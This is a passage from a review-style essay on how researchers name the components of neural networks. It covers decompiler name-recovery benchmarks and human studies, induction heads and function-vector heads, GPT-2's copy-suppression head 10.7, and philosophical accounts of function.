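The rows come from different datasets, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Vasilescu and Schwartz report the large drop for DIRE in *Recovering Meaningful Variable Names in Decompiled Code*. It reflects how many of the test functions were also in its training data. Pal and colleagues measured the overlap between training and test data at 79.9% for DIRE and 65.5% for DIRTY. Much of this overlap is common library functions, which analysts can already recognise with other tools, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for unfamiliar code.

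When Pal and colleagues trained all three systems on the same data, VarBERT recovered 50.7% of names, DIRTY 38.0% and DIRE 35.9%. DIRTY's score included cases where the "correct" answer was itself a placeholder such as `v2`. Without those cases, it fell to 18.6%.

Chen and colleagues expected types to be easier than names because memory layout rules out many candidates, and their results support this. Guessing the most common type for a variable's size is right 23.6% of the time. Memory layout doesn't narrow down names in the same way. In the library example, the four bytes that `a1` occupies are some evidence that it is an integer, but not that it counts days.

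Types are easier to recover mainly when they are simple. A "type" in this test includes more than a storage format. To match a structure exactly, DIRTY must also recover its name and the names of its fields, such as a `point` with an `x` and a `y`. Its accuracy on structures in unfamiliar functions was 54.6%, close to its accuracy for all types, but structures made up only 1.8% of the variables. On a separate set of standard Unix programs, where the researchers scored only the layout and ignored type and field names, DIRTY was right for 76.8% of all variables but only 15.7% of those involving structures.

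*REBENCH* (Won, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse order, with names recovered better than types. It tested seven open language models with 13 to 15 billion parameters, using the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of answers found and has a maximum of 1. The best score for variable names was about 0.24, while no model reached 0.06 for types. The scoring explains part of the gap, because types had to match exactly but names got credit for synonyms. The researchers had also replaced the decompiler's own types with placeholders such as `TYPE1`, which removed much of the evidence about storage that DIRTY uses. The models were small and are far behind the best current ones, so their low scores are weak evidence of what language models can now do.

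Exact matching is too strict for names. It counts VarBERT's prediction as an error if it gives `enable` where the programmer wrote `enabled`, or `buf` where the programmer wrote `buffer`. Won and colleagues cite a finding that two developers independently pick the same name for a function only 6.9% of the time, so a good analyst would score badly on this test. VarBERT probably does much better than 6.9% because C code has many conventional variable names, such as `len`.

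Giving credit for synonyms creates a different problem. Won and colleagues split names into words and compare the words. In their example, the original name is `extract_trim_name` and the prediction is `get_file_name`. "Name" matches, "get" counts as a synonym of "extract", and only "trim" is missing, so the prediction gets an F1 score of 0.8. But an analyst reading it would expect the function to fetch a file's name and wouldn't know that it trims anything.

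### Whether predicted names help analysts

Pal and colleagues gave 27 students with reverse-engineering training 13 decompiled functions, some with names predicted by VarBERT and some with the decompiler's default names. For each function, the students chose among four descriptions of what it did. They were right 66.7% of the time with predicted names and 55.5% without, and took 110 seconds on average instead of 124. But the researchers used only functions for which at least 75% of the predicted names were correct, so the experiment shows that mostly correct names help, not that VarBERT's typical output does.

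In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025), Yang, Grandel and colleagues asked 40 people with reverse-engineering experience, 30 of them students, two questions about each of four functions. Participants saw each function either as the decompiler printed it or with DIRTY's names and types added. The researchers did not filter these additions for accuracy. The additions made no significant difference to participants' accuracy or speed, although participants preferred the predicted names to the defaults.

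One function, `postorder`, visits every node of a tree and calls a second function at each. Its arguments are the tree, the function to call, and some auxiliary data. DIRTY suggested reasonable labels but put two of them on the wrong arguments. It named the function to call `e` and the auxiliary data `cmp`, with a type that marked the data as a comparison function. Participants had to match the arguments to their purposes. Almost everyone with the default names succeeded, while nearly half of those with DIRTY's labels failed.

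The code showed the answer in the call `(e)(cmp, t)`. Only a function can stand in the first position, so `e` had to be the function despite its label. Participants who answered correctly generally said they had looked at how the code used the variables, while those who answered wrongly had relied on the names and types. Avidan and Feitelson similarly found that some original names in Java libraries misled developers, but here a machine generated the names. In another function, DIRTY named a variable `ret` although the function never returned it, and participants with DIRTY's labels took about three and a half minutes longer to answer one question correctly.

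Yang and colleagues also checked whether names closer to the originals led to better answers. On several measures, greater similarity was associated with slower work and, in some cases, more errors. They conclude that similarity scores don't predict comprehension. They may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for this, because the similarity scores differed only between functions, of which there were four. If the function with the names closest to the originals also had the hardest questions, the same correlation would appear.

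*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied language models in a more realistic setting. Its 24 novices and 24 experts each worked on two reverse-engineering challenges, one with a language model that could, among other things, summarise functions, rename variables and look for vulnerabilities. With the model, novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98% and matched that of experts, who gained little. Participants also recovered at least 66% more names, comments and types, but these were unhelpful more often than not. The summaries may therefore have helped novices more than the names did, though the study's main results don't separate the two effects.

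### The original source as an answer key

All the recovery rates above depend on compiling a program twice, or compiling it once and then removing the names. This gives researchers millions of variables whose original names are known, without human labellers. An analyst studying real malware doesn't have the original names, and whoever wrote it may have deliberately disguised the code, so accuracy on open-source programs is only a rough guide to accuracy on malware. Still, if a variable existed in the source, the analyst's name for it corresponds to a definite name in a file somewhere.

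A match with that file shows that the analyst has recovered the programmer's name for the variable, but not that the name was a good one. A system that recovered `targetString`, the name of an integer in Avidan and Feitelson's experiment, would get a perfect score for a misleading name. Conversely, `days_late` would be a good name in the library program even if the original was `n`.

Whether a name fits depends on how the program uses the variable, and the `postorder` example shows that an analyst can sometimes check this without the source code. This second kind of check also applies to language models. Researchers have no original name to compare with the label "Texas" for a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they have to test the label against what the feature does.

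## Induction heads: one name, two definitions

An induction head is an attention head that helps a language model continue a repeated sequence. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely to come next, a pattern written as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The name refers to inductive reasoning, in which people also expect the next case to resemble an earlier one. Researchers at Anthropic have defined the term twice. Their 2021 definition describes how two heads together produce the behaviour, which makes the name a representational label. Their 2022 definition makes it a semantic label because it requires only the behaviour, so a head can meet it without using the 2021 mechanism.

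### How two heads continue a sequence

Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. At each position, a head computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The attention weight A_ij from position i to position j is large when the query at i and the key at j have a large dot product, and the weights from each position add up to 1. The head then adds

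o_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O v_j

to the residual stream at position i, where v_j is the value at j and W_O is a learned matrix. Queries and keys therefore determine where the head takes information from, and values determine what it takes.

Suppose the text so far is "the old owl saw the old". A head in the first layer attends mainly to the token just before the current one, whatever that token is, and adds information about it to the stream. Researchers call this a previous-token head.

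| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | Nothing useful |
| 2 | old | "the" came before |
| 3 | owl | "old" came before |
| 4 | saw | "owl" came before |
| 5 | the | "saw" came before |
| 6 | old | "the" came before |

The induction head is in the second layer. At position 6 it computes a query from the current token, "old". Its keys come from the right-hand column of the table, so the query matches the key at position 3 and the head attends there. Its values come from the tokens themselves, so it copies "owl" and raises that token's logit. If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to the first token in the text and does almost nothing.

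The mechanism needs two layers because the stream at position 3 holds "owl" but nothing about "old" until the previous-token head has acted. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this by changing the architecture so that each key could include part of the key from one position earlier. One-layer models normally improve little at prediction as a text goes on, but with this change they improved more.

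### A definition by test scores

Olsson and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2021 paper, admitted that it had been "a bit vague on the exact definition". It had applied the name to a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They now wanted to study models with up to 13 billion parameters, whose MLPs made it too hard to work out the mechanism from the weights. So they defined an induction head by two properties that it shows on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

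- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give a standard formula for the first property. For a block of s random tokens followed by the same block again, the score is

(1/(s − 1)) Σ A_{s+i, i+1}, summed from i = 1 to s − 1.

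With s = 50, token 57 repeats token 7, so the score counts the attention from token 57 to token 8. The tokens are random, since in ordinary text a head might attend to "owl" just because the word often appears with "old".

The definition does not specify a mechanism, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different one in OpenAI's GPT-2. In the owl example, an earlier head at position 6 would attend to the previous "old", at position 2, and copy its position number. The induction head would then add one to that number and attend to position 3. Both mechanisms produce the same behaviour, so both heads are induction heads under the 2022 definition.

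Later researchers often use only half of the test. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) says that its induction heads should in principle show both properties, but uses prefix matching as a proxy. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also ranks heads by attention alone, with a cut-off that depends on the shape of the ranking. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, take the top 2% of heads in each model, which labels some heads as induction heads in any model, however low their scores. The choice of cut-off matters because *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) found that scores varied widely between Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models, while most heads within a model had similar scores.

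### From one definition to the other

Alexandre Variengien, in *Some common confusion about induction heads*, argues that many texts switch between the definitions. They typically introduce induction heads as a two-head circuit, then say that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes later. The circuit description comes from taking apart a toy model, while the claim about in-context learning concerns heads that researchers identified by their scores in much larger models. A reader who combines the two will conclude that researchers know how large models learn from context, and Variengien had met many people who believed this.

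Variengien is right that the Anthropic papers do not make this claim, but they make the mistake easy. In their introduction, Olsson and colleagues call the induction head a circuit and suggest that large models contain circuits with "the same or similar mechanism". They present this as a hypothesis and describe most of their evidence for large models as correlational. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is a recent example of the mistake. It defines induction heads as a circuit of at least two heads, credits Olsson and colleagues with the discovery, and then reports their findings about in-context learning. Barez and colleagues are more careful, saying that the two-head circuit is sufficient in the small model and that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger ones.

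Variengien also doubts that a test on random tokens reveals much about what a head does with ordinary text. A head might normally use context in some complicated way and fall back on induction when the tokens are random because nothing else helps. In GPT-2 small, for instance, two "name mover" heads, which help complete sentences with a person's name, are in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying. The test can also miss heads. Variengien reports that some heads in the same model depend heavily on distant context but have low induction scores.

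### How much the simple circuit explains

The two-head account is incomplete even for a two-layer model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, on a model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Causal scrubbing sends the real text only along the paths that are important under the hypothesis being tested, and unrelated text along the others. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict about as well as before.

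The researchers looked at predictions after tokens where induction tends to be useful. The model's loss, which measures prediction error, was 0.160 on these predictions and rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received unrelated text. They then measured how much of this 0.053 difference each hypothesis recovered.

| Hypothesis about the induction heads | Difference restored |
|---|---|
| Values depend only on the token at that position | 90% |
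| Keys depend only on the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries depend only on the current token | 51% |
| All three together | 35% |
| Also include the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also treat three first-layer heads as always attending to the current token when forming queries | 86% |

These percentages can be negative or exceed 100%, so a score of 35% does not mean that the circuit is 35% of the mechanism. Variengien was unsure whether the simple account was mostly true but missing details, or covered only a small part of what happens. When Redwood described the experiment to some of the people who had proposed the circuit, their guesses about the result were roughly right.

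The account did better in a different test. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood replaced the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones. A head that always attended to the previous token restored 99% of the loss difference caused by ablating the real previous-token head. An induction head that attended only to exact [A][B] … [A] matches, or otherwise to the first token, restored about 65%, and including two-token matches added another 10%. These percentages are not directly comparable with Redwood's other results, but they suggest that the description of where these heads attend is more accurate than the simple account of how they find those positions.

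### Long prefixes and translation

Some induction heads need more than one matching token. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares two heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, 5.1 and 5.5. When a single random token was repeated, head 5.5 had an induction score of about 0.7 and head 5.1 scored below 0.3. With longer repeats, head 5.1's score rose above 0.7.

The researchers then took real passages with a repeat of at least two tokens and changed them so that only one token matched, much like changing "the old owl saw the old" to "the old owl saw an old". Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43. Both are induction heads, but someone who relied on the name would wrongly predict what head 5.1 does in the changed passages. The researchers also estimated from SAE features that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at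 least two tasks.

Induction heads can also differ in which earlier occurrence of a token they attend to. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, a phrase from *Richard III* repeated seven times and examined induction heads in a single layer. One attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. When they scrambled the words of the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it. A head that matched only single tokens should still have attended to the scrambled copy.

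Olsson and colleagues had already found induction heads that do more than repeat tokens. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head attended to the corresponding word in an earlier sentence when the text switched between English, French and German. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, perhaps because later layers have to process its output before it becomes a word in the right language. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such a head may follow a more general rule, in which A and B need only resemble their earlier counterparts. Copying would then be a special case of this rule, just as translating English into English is a special case of translation. If so, "induction" in the narrow sense describes only what the head does on the test.

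Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models rely mainly on different heads for copying and for translation. They took one head's output at a time from a prompt with a repeated sequence and inserted it into a prompt without one. With random tokens, they looked for heads that made the next token more likely, and called these token induction heads. With real words, such as "waxwing", which a model may split into "w", "ax" and "wing", they looked for heads whose output just before "w" made the later "ax" more likely, which suggests that the head carries the whole word. They called these concept induction heads. There was little overlap between the heads that ranked highest on the two tests.

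Ablating the leading token heads in Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, left it unable to repeat nonsense but still able to translate. Ablating concept heads damaged translation but left verbatim copying intact. With 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated, and a related model turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. The separation was weaker for single-token words and less clear in one of the four models, so token heads may still help with some translation. A concept head attends to the end of the next word rather than to the next token, so calling it an induction head extends the term beyond its 2022 definition.

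### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Induction heads attracted interest largely because Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that these heads perform most in-context learning, even in large models. A rival explanation involves function-vector (FV) heads, which carry information about the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for a task, such as giving antonyms. They then insert this average while the model processes prompts with shuffled example answers, and check whether the correct answer becomes more likely. The sum of these averages across several FV heads is a function vector, which can make the model do the task without useful examples.

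Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of FV heads had no members in common, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But FV heads also scored high on induction, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile, so earlier ablation studies had confused the effects of the two. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top FV heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy on tasks with examples as they did when random heads were ablated. Ablating FV heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced accuracy much more.

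But "in-context learning" also has two definitions: learning a task from examples, and predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues measured the second by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token and the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Their results therefore count against induction heads as the main explanation for learning a task from examples, but not against the heads' usefulness for predicting long texts.

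Labels can also go out of date during training. In Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads around step 16,000. Many FV heads began with high induction scores that later declined, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They conjecture that learning induction helps models learn the more complex FV mechanism.

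Şahin and colleagues tested a version of that idea by training a billion-parameter model without counting its errors on tokens that induction could predict, which were 31.7% of the training data. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and was 66% less accurate than a normally trained model at repeating random tokens. But on 34 tasks that require new answers instead of copied ones, it averaged 19.5% against the normal model's 20.6%. When the researchers removed examples that happened to share the correct answer, it outscored the normal model, 22.1% to 15.1%. Strong induction heads are evidently not needed to learn such tasks, although the experiment did not eliminate them completely.

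How much a model relies on each kind of head also depends on its architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that models that gain layers during training, or run the same layers repeatedly, rely more on induction heads than standard models do. Even in these models, ablating FV heads impaired learning from examples more than ablating induction heads did.

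"Function-vector head" has also turned out to be a mixed category. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some candidate heads in Pythia models support the correct answer and others suppress it. Ablating the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, ablating both groups left the model's average preference for the correct answer almost unchanged, so someone who tested only the whole category might have concluded that the heads had no effect.

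The contrast with induction is not entirely clear either. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.82 between FV heads and "symbolic induction" heads, which continue abstract patterns such as ABA regardless of the words used. In its own experiment, adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy on ABA patterns from 1% to 86%. Accuracy was still 65% when the symbolic induction heads were ablated, and the ablation made no difference on ABB patterns, so the function vector could largely replace the output of those heads. If FV heads do perform induction over abstract symbols, they differ from ordinary induction heads mainly in what A and B stand for.

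### The case for keeping the name

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) regards induction heads as a good candidate for a part that researchers can identify across models. Their function concerns sequences of tokens, the units that language models operate on, and finding an earlier match is obviously useful for predicting the next token. By contrast, a label such as "Texas" starts from a category people already had, and someone must decide which texts belong to it. A program can compute an induction score without that judgement, although a person still has to choose the cut-off.

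The behaviour also appears across many models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and found that induction heads formed early in training in every model with more than one layer, with or without MLPs. Tom Lieberum applied their test to publicly available GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found likely induction heads in those too.

Trott adds that induction heads tend to appear at similar relative depths and that, by definition, they have the same relationship to other heads, as members of induction circuits. The evidence for these points is weaker. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* found considerable variation in where high-scoring heads appear. Only the 2021 definition includes the relationship to other heads, and the GPT-2 heads that work with position numbers would not satisfy it.

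Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, uses "induction circuit" for the combination of a previous-token head and an induction head. With a separate name for the mechanism, a researcher can call a head in a large model an induction head because it passes the test, and leave open whether it belongs to an induction circuit.

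## Head 10.7 in GPT-2: renamed as the evidence widened

GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. Researchers number both from zero, so head 10.7 is the eighth head in the eleventh layer. In 2022 one group called it a negative name mover, because it lowered the score of the correct name in a particular kind of sentence. A year later another group studied the same head on ordinary text, which was far more varied. They found that it also lowers the scores of many other words, and described its main job as copy suppression.

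### The indirect-object task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should end with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They made the sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and things. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

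To complete these sentences, it is enough to find all the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads and argued that these carry out roughly this procedure. They worked backwards from the output with a method called path patching. For each head, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the head's output to one chosen destination with the output it would produce if the sentence contained three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, the head was helping the model choose the correct name through that path.

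Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 helped most at the output. From the last word, they attend mainly to "Mary", and they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. To check whether they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers.

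Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead increased the logit difference. These heads also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. They passed the copying test 98% of the time when the sign of their output was reversed, compared with 12% for an average head, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. They guessed that such heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would help because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

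| Name | What the heads do in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous token head | Copies information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token head | Attends from the second "John" to the first and passes on its position |
| Induction head | Attends from the second "John" to the token after the first, and also passes on the position |
| S-inhibition head | Makes the name movers attend less to "John", the subject (S) |
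| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and raises her logit |
| Negative name mover | Attends to "Mary" and lowers her logit |
| Backup name mover | Takes over from the name movers when researchers ablate them |

All seven are semantic labels for roles specific to this task's circuit. The "S" in "S-inhibition" is the subject, which appears twice in every template. The induction heads passed the usual test on random tokens, but here the circuit uses their output to locate the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

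"Backup name mover" describes what a head does in a damaged model, so it is a poor guide to what the head normally does. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They gave the backup label to the eight heads that then had the most direct influence. In the intact model, four of these closely resembled name movers, two copied both names, one copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

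With all other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. It did worse on a test of completeness, in which the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared their performance. For the worst sets of heads they found, the results differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original logit difference, so the circuit was incomplete. *Case Study*, an assessment of the circuit on the Mechanistic Validity website, cites later work in which the 87% fell below 50% under other methods of ablation. It also argues that "name mover" implies a more general job than the evidence supports. The same objection applies to "negative name mover", since the copying test used only names and could not show what head 10.7 does with other words.

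### One mechanism behind two names

Olsson and colleagues had already noticed heads that do the opposite of induction. When a sequence repeats, these heads find the token that came next the first time and make it less likely. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) called them anti-induction heads and suspected that they worked the same way as the negative name movers. The researchers scored heads from several families of models on both tasks. Among heads with positive scores on both, those that scored high on one usually scored high on the other, and head 10.7 ranked first on both.

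Their explanation was a single mechanism, copy suppression, which they illustrated with "All's fair in love and war":

1. After "and", earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

Unlike an induction head, whose query comes from the current token, head 10.7 forms its query largely from the token the model is about to predict, and attends to earlier occurrences of that token. In the Mary sentence, the name movers have made "Mary" the likely answer, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. In a repeated random sequence, induction heads supply the prediction and head 10.7 lowers its logit in the same way. The two older names therefore describe the same response to predictions from two sources.

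The response is often useful in ordinary text. One passage from the researchers' sample mentions Beijing and continues with "A university in", after which earlier layers predict "Beijing" again. The head suppresses this prediction, and the correct next word is "Northeastern".

Copy suppression also explains part of the odd result with the backup heads. When researchers ablate the name movers, the "Mary" prediction is weaker, so the negative heads stop pushing it down and the logit difference partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the later heads' compensation to heads 10.7 and 11.10.

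### Evidence from the weights

The researchers also looked for the mechanism in the head's weights, which do not depend on a choice of sentences. They first calculated

W_U W_OV E,

where E holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary, taken after the model's first MLP, W_OV is the matrix that turns what the head attends to into its output, and W_U converts that output into logits. The result is a square table with a row and a column for each token. The column for "love" lists how every token's logit would change if the head attended only to "love". If the head suppresses what it attends to, the entries on the diagonal, where a token affects itself, should be very negative. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten lowest in its column. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "their".

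A second table, W_U W_QK E, measures how strongly the head would attend to one token while the model is predicting another. A head that does copy suppression should attend most to the predicted token itself, and this was true for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

The researchers tested a trivial explanation for the match. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so the head could simply be attending to vectors that resemble its query. When they repeated the calculation with the vector of an input token in place of the prediction, the match was much weaker, which counts against this explanation.

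Both tables are idealised because they assume that each position holds information about only one token. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases, close to the figure from the weights. The account of attention is less well supported. When the researchers restricted the head's real queries to the directions of predicted tokens, they recovered less of its effect, so the queries must use other information too.

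### What the 76.9% measures

To measure how much of the head's effect is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else. The head's output is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens. They kept only the contributions from the 5% of those tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. They then reduced each remaining contribution to the part that directly lowers its own token's logit.

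They then compared the model's predictions before and after, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical. If D_CS is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_MA is the average divergence when the head's whole direct effect is replaced with its mean, then

share explained = 1 − D_CS/D_MA = 76.9%.

The text came from OpenWebText, a public replica of GPT-2's training data, so the figure covers a much wider range of language than the 15 templates did. It covers only the head's direct effect on the output, but the indirect effects it leaves out are fairly small, since ablating the direct path raised the model's loss by 0.0102 and ablating the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. More importantly, the test keeps the head's own attention weights, so it does not explain when the head will act or how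 strongly.

The method is also somewhat generous. Filtering the tokens without trimming their contributions preserved 95.2% of the effect, so this step removed very little. The published version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to other heads in the last three layers. Either step alone often preserved more than half of a head's effect, even for heads that do not suppress copies. Head 10.7 still had the highest score with both steps combined, which distinguishes it from the other heads, but a wrong explanation would not necessarily score 0%.

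The result changes with the measure as well. KL divergence measures how much the head changes the predictions, whether or not they improve. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's average benefit to the loss, but only 45% of its effect when increases and decreases in loss both count as positive amounts. Head 10.7 makes predictions worse on almost as many tokens as it makes them better. Most heads in the last three layers are also harmful on more than a quarter of tokens. McDougall and colleagues claim to have explained "at least 76.9% of the role" of the head, but "at least" is hard to justify when another reasonable measure gives 45%.

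Even the new name is slightly too narrow. In 42% of the cases with strong attention, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. The most suppressed token was usually a closely related word. For example, the head attended to "prisons" but mainly suppressed "prison", and attended to "Wrap" but mainly suppressed "wrapping". The researchers suggest the name "semantic copy suppression", but most of these related words are different forms of the same word, so "semantic" may be too broad.

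The name also fits heads in other models imperfectly. The researchers found copy-suppressing heads in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, but their effects were weaker. Some suppressed copies in ordinary text but did not show anti-induction. On the indirect-object task, Llama 2's heads did not divide into positive and negative ones.

### What the head is for

The name "copy suppression" describes what the head does, but the evidence allows several answers about what it is for. Most heads make GPT-2's predictions more certain, while head 10.7 makes them less certain. Removing its direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. One could therefore call it a calibration head, which fits Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging.

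McDougall and colleagues thought that better calibration might be a side effect, and offered two other reasons why such a head might form. A word that has appeared once in a text is often more likely to appear again, so early heads may learn to copy too readily, and later heads may learn to correct them. Alternatively, using the same matrix at the input and the output may bias the model towards repeating the current token, and the head could counteract this bias. The second explanation does not account for similar heads in models with separate matrices.

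Philosophers of science have two main accounts of what "function" means for things that nobody designed. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defines a part's function by what it contributes to an ability of the system that contains it. Doing something is a part's function, relative to an analysis of the system's ability, if the part can do it and the analysis adequately explains that ability partly by appealing to the part's capacity to do it. A worker's function on an assembly line is whichever of the worker's abilities helps explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes several products, the same task may matter for one and not for another. Craver, in *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy*, calls these role functions and connects them with how a mechanism's parts are organised.

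The other account defines function by history. Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan developed this into a theory of "proper functions", in which an item has a function if it was copied from earlier items that performed that function and exists because they did. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, since hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood.

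Cummins rejected the idea that a function explains a part's presence, except where someone put the part there for a reason. He imagined a stone from a ruined building that falls onto a mosaic and sticks there. For centuries the local people tell the time by its shadow. Telling the time is the stone's function, but that doesn't explain why the stone is there.

Ablation shows that the trained model predicts text better with head 10.7 than without it, and copy suppression explains most of that benefit. This supports assigning the head a function in Cummins's sense, which is relative to the ability being studied. Suppressing copies is the head's function in predicting ordinary text, but the head hinders the model in choosing "Mary" over "John", so an explanation of the model's success at that task can leave it out. The name "negative name mover" accurately described this effect but was a poor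 guide to the head's function.

Head 10.7 could have formed for one reason and become useful for another, as McDougall and colleagues point out. Training changes the weights in small steps that tend to lower the loss, so a head's usefulness suggests why it formed but does not settle the question. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head's suppression of related words may have developed later. They proposed examining copies of a model saved during training to see whether negative heads appear at the same time as heads that copy, but did not report having done this.

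Millikan's theory is also hard to apply to training, because training revises a single network and does not copy successful heads. She allows for derived functions, which a thing can get from the process that produced it. One could say that training's function is to lower the loss and that its products inherit this function, but then every head would have the same function, which would not help anyone choose between the labels "copy suppression" and "calibration".

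### Moving a computation to another prompt

Researchers often assign a role to a head after showing that it is necessary for the model to perform a task and that its activations contain information about the task. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests whether such a head also carries a computation that can be moved to another prompt. For example, if a head holds the instruction to add, inserting its activation into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

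The study used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. Quirke asked four things about the selected heads:

- Does ablating the head damage this kind of question more than others?
- Can a simple classifier tell from the activation which computation the prompt requests?
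- Does restoring the head's original activation repair the damage?
- Does moving the activation to a prompt that requests a different computation change the answer accordingly?

Ablating five of Qwen's heads for questions about time lowered the log-probability of the correct answer to those questions by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. When the activation came from another subtraction prompt instead, the log-probability of that prompt's answer rose by 1.338. The head was carrying general information about the source prompt, and there was no evidence that it carried addition in particular.

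No head passed all four tests. Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. The transferred activations had almost no effect, the wrong effect, or no more effect than the controls.

The negative result is weaker than it first appears, because the method may miss some computations that heads carry. Quirke checked the method with a function vector already known to carry a task. Inserting the vector into a prompt that left the task open raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. The vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly requested the opposite task, and the tests on heads also used prompts with explicit requests. In a small model trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention overrode the request 94% of the time, but only one of three training runs produced a model with a direction suitable for the intervention.

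Quirke did not test head 10.7, and the name "copy suppression" does not imply that the head would pass Quirke's test. The name predicts how the head responds to its input text, which McDougall and colleagues checked on a broad sample. Quirke's results are a bigger problem for a name such as "addition head", if it means that the head makes the rest of the model add.

### Circuits that serve several tasks

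Naming a circuit after a task suggests that the same parts perform the task across examples, and that they matter more for this task than for others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: indirect objects, addition, Boolean logic, a question about colours, and two sets of science questions.

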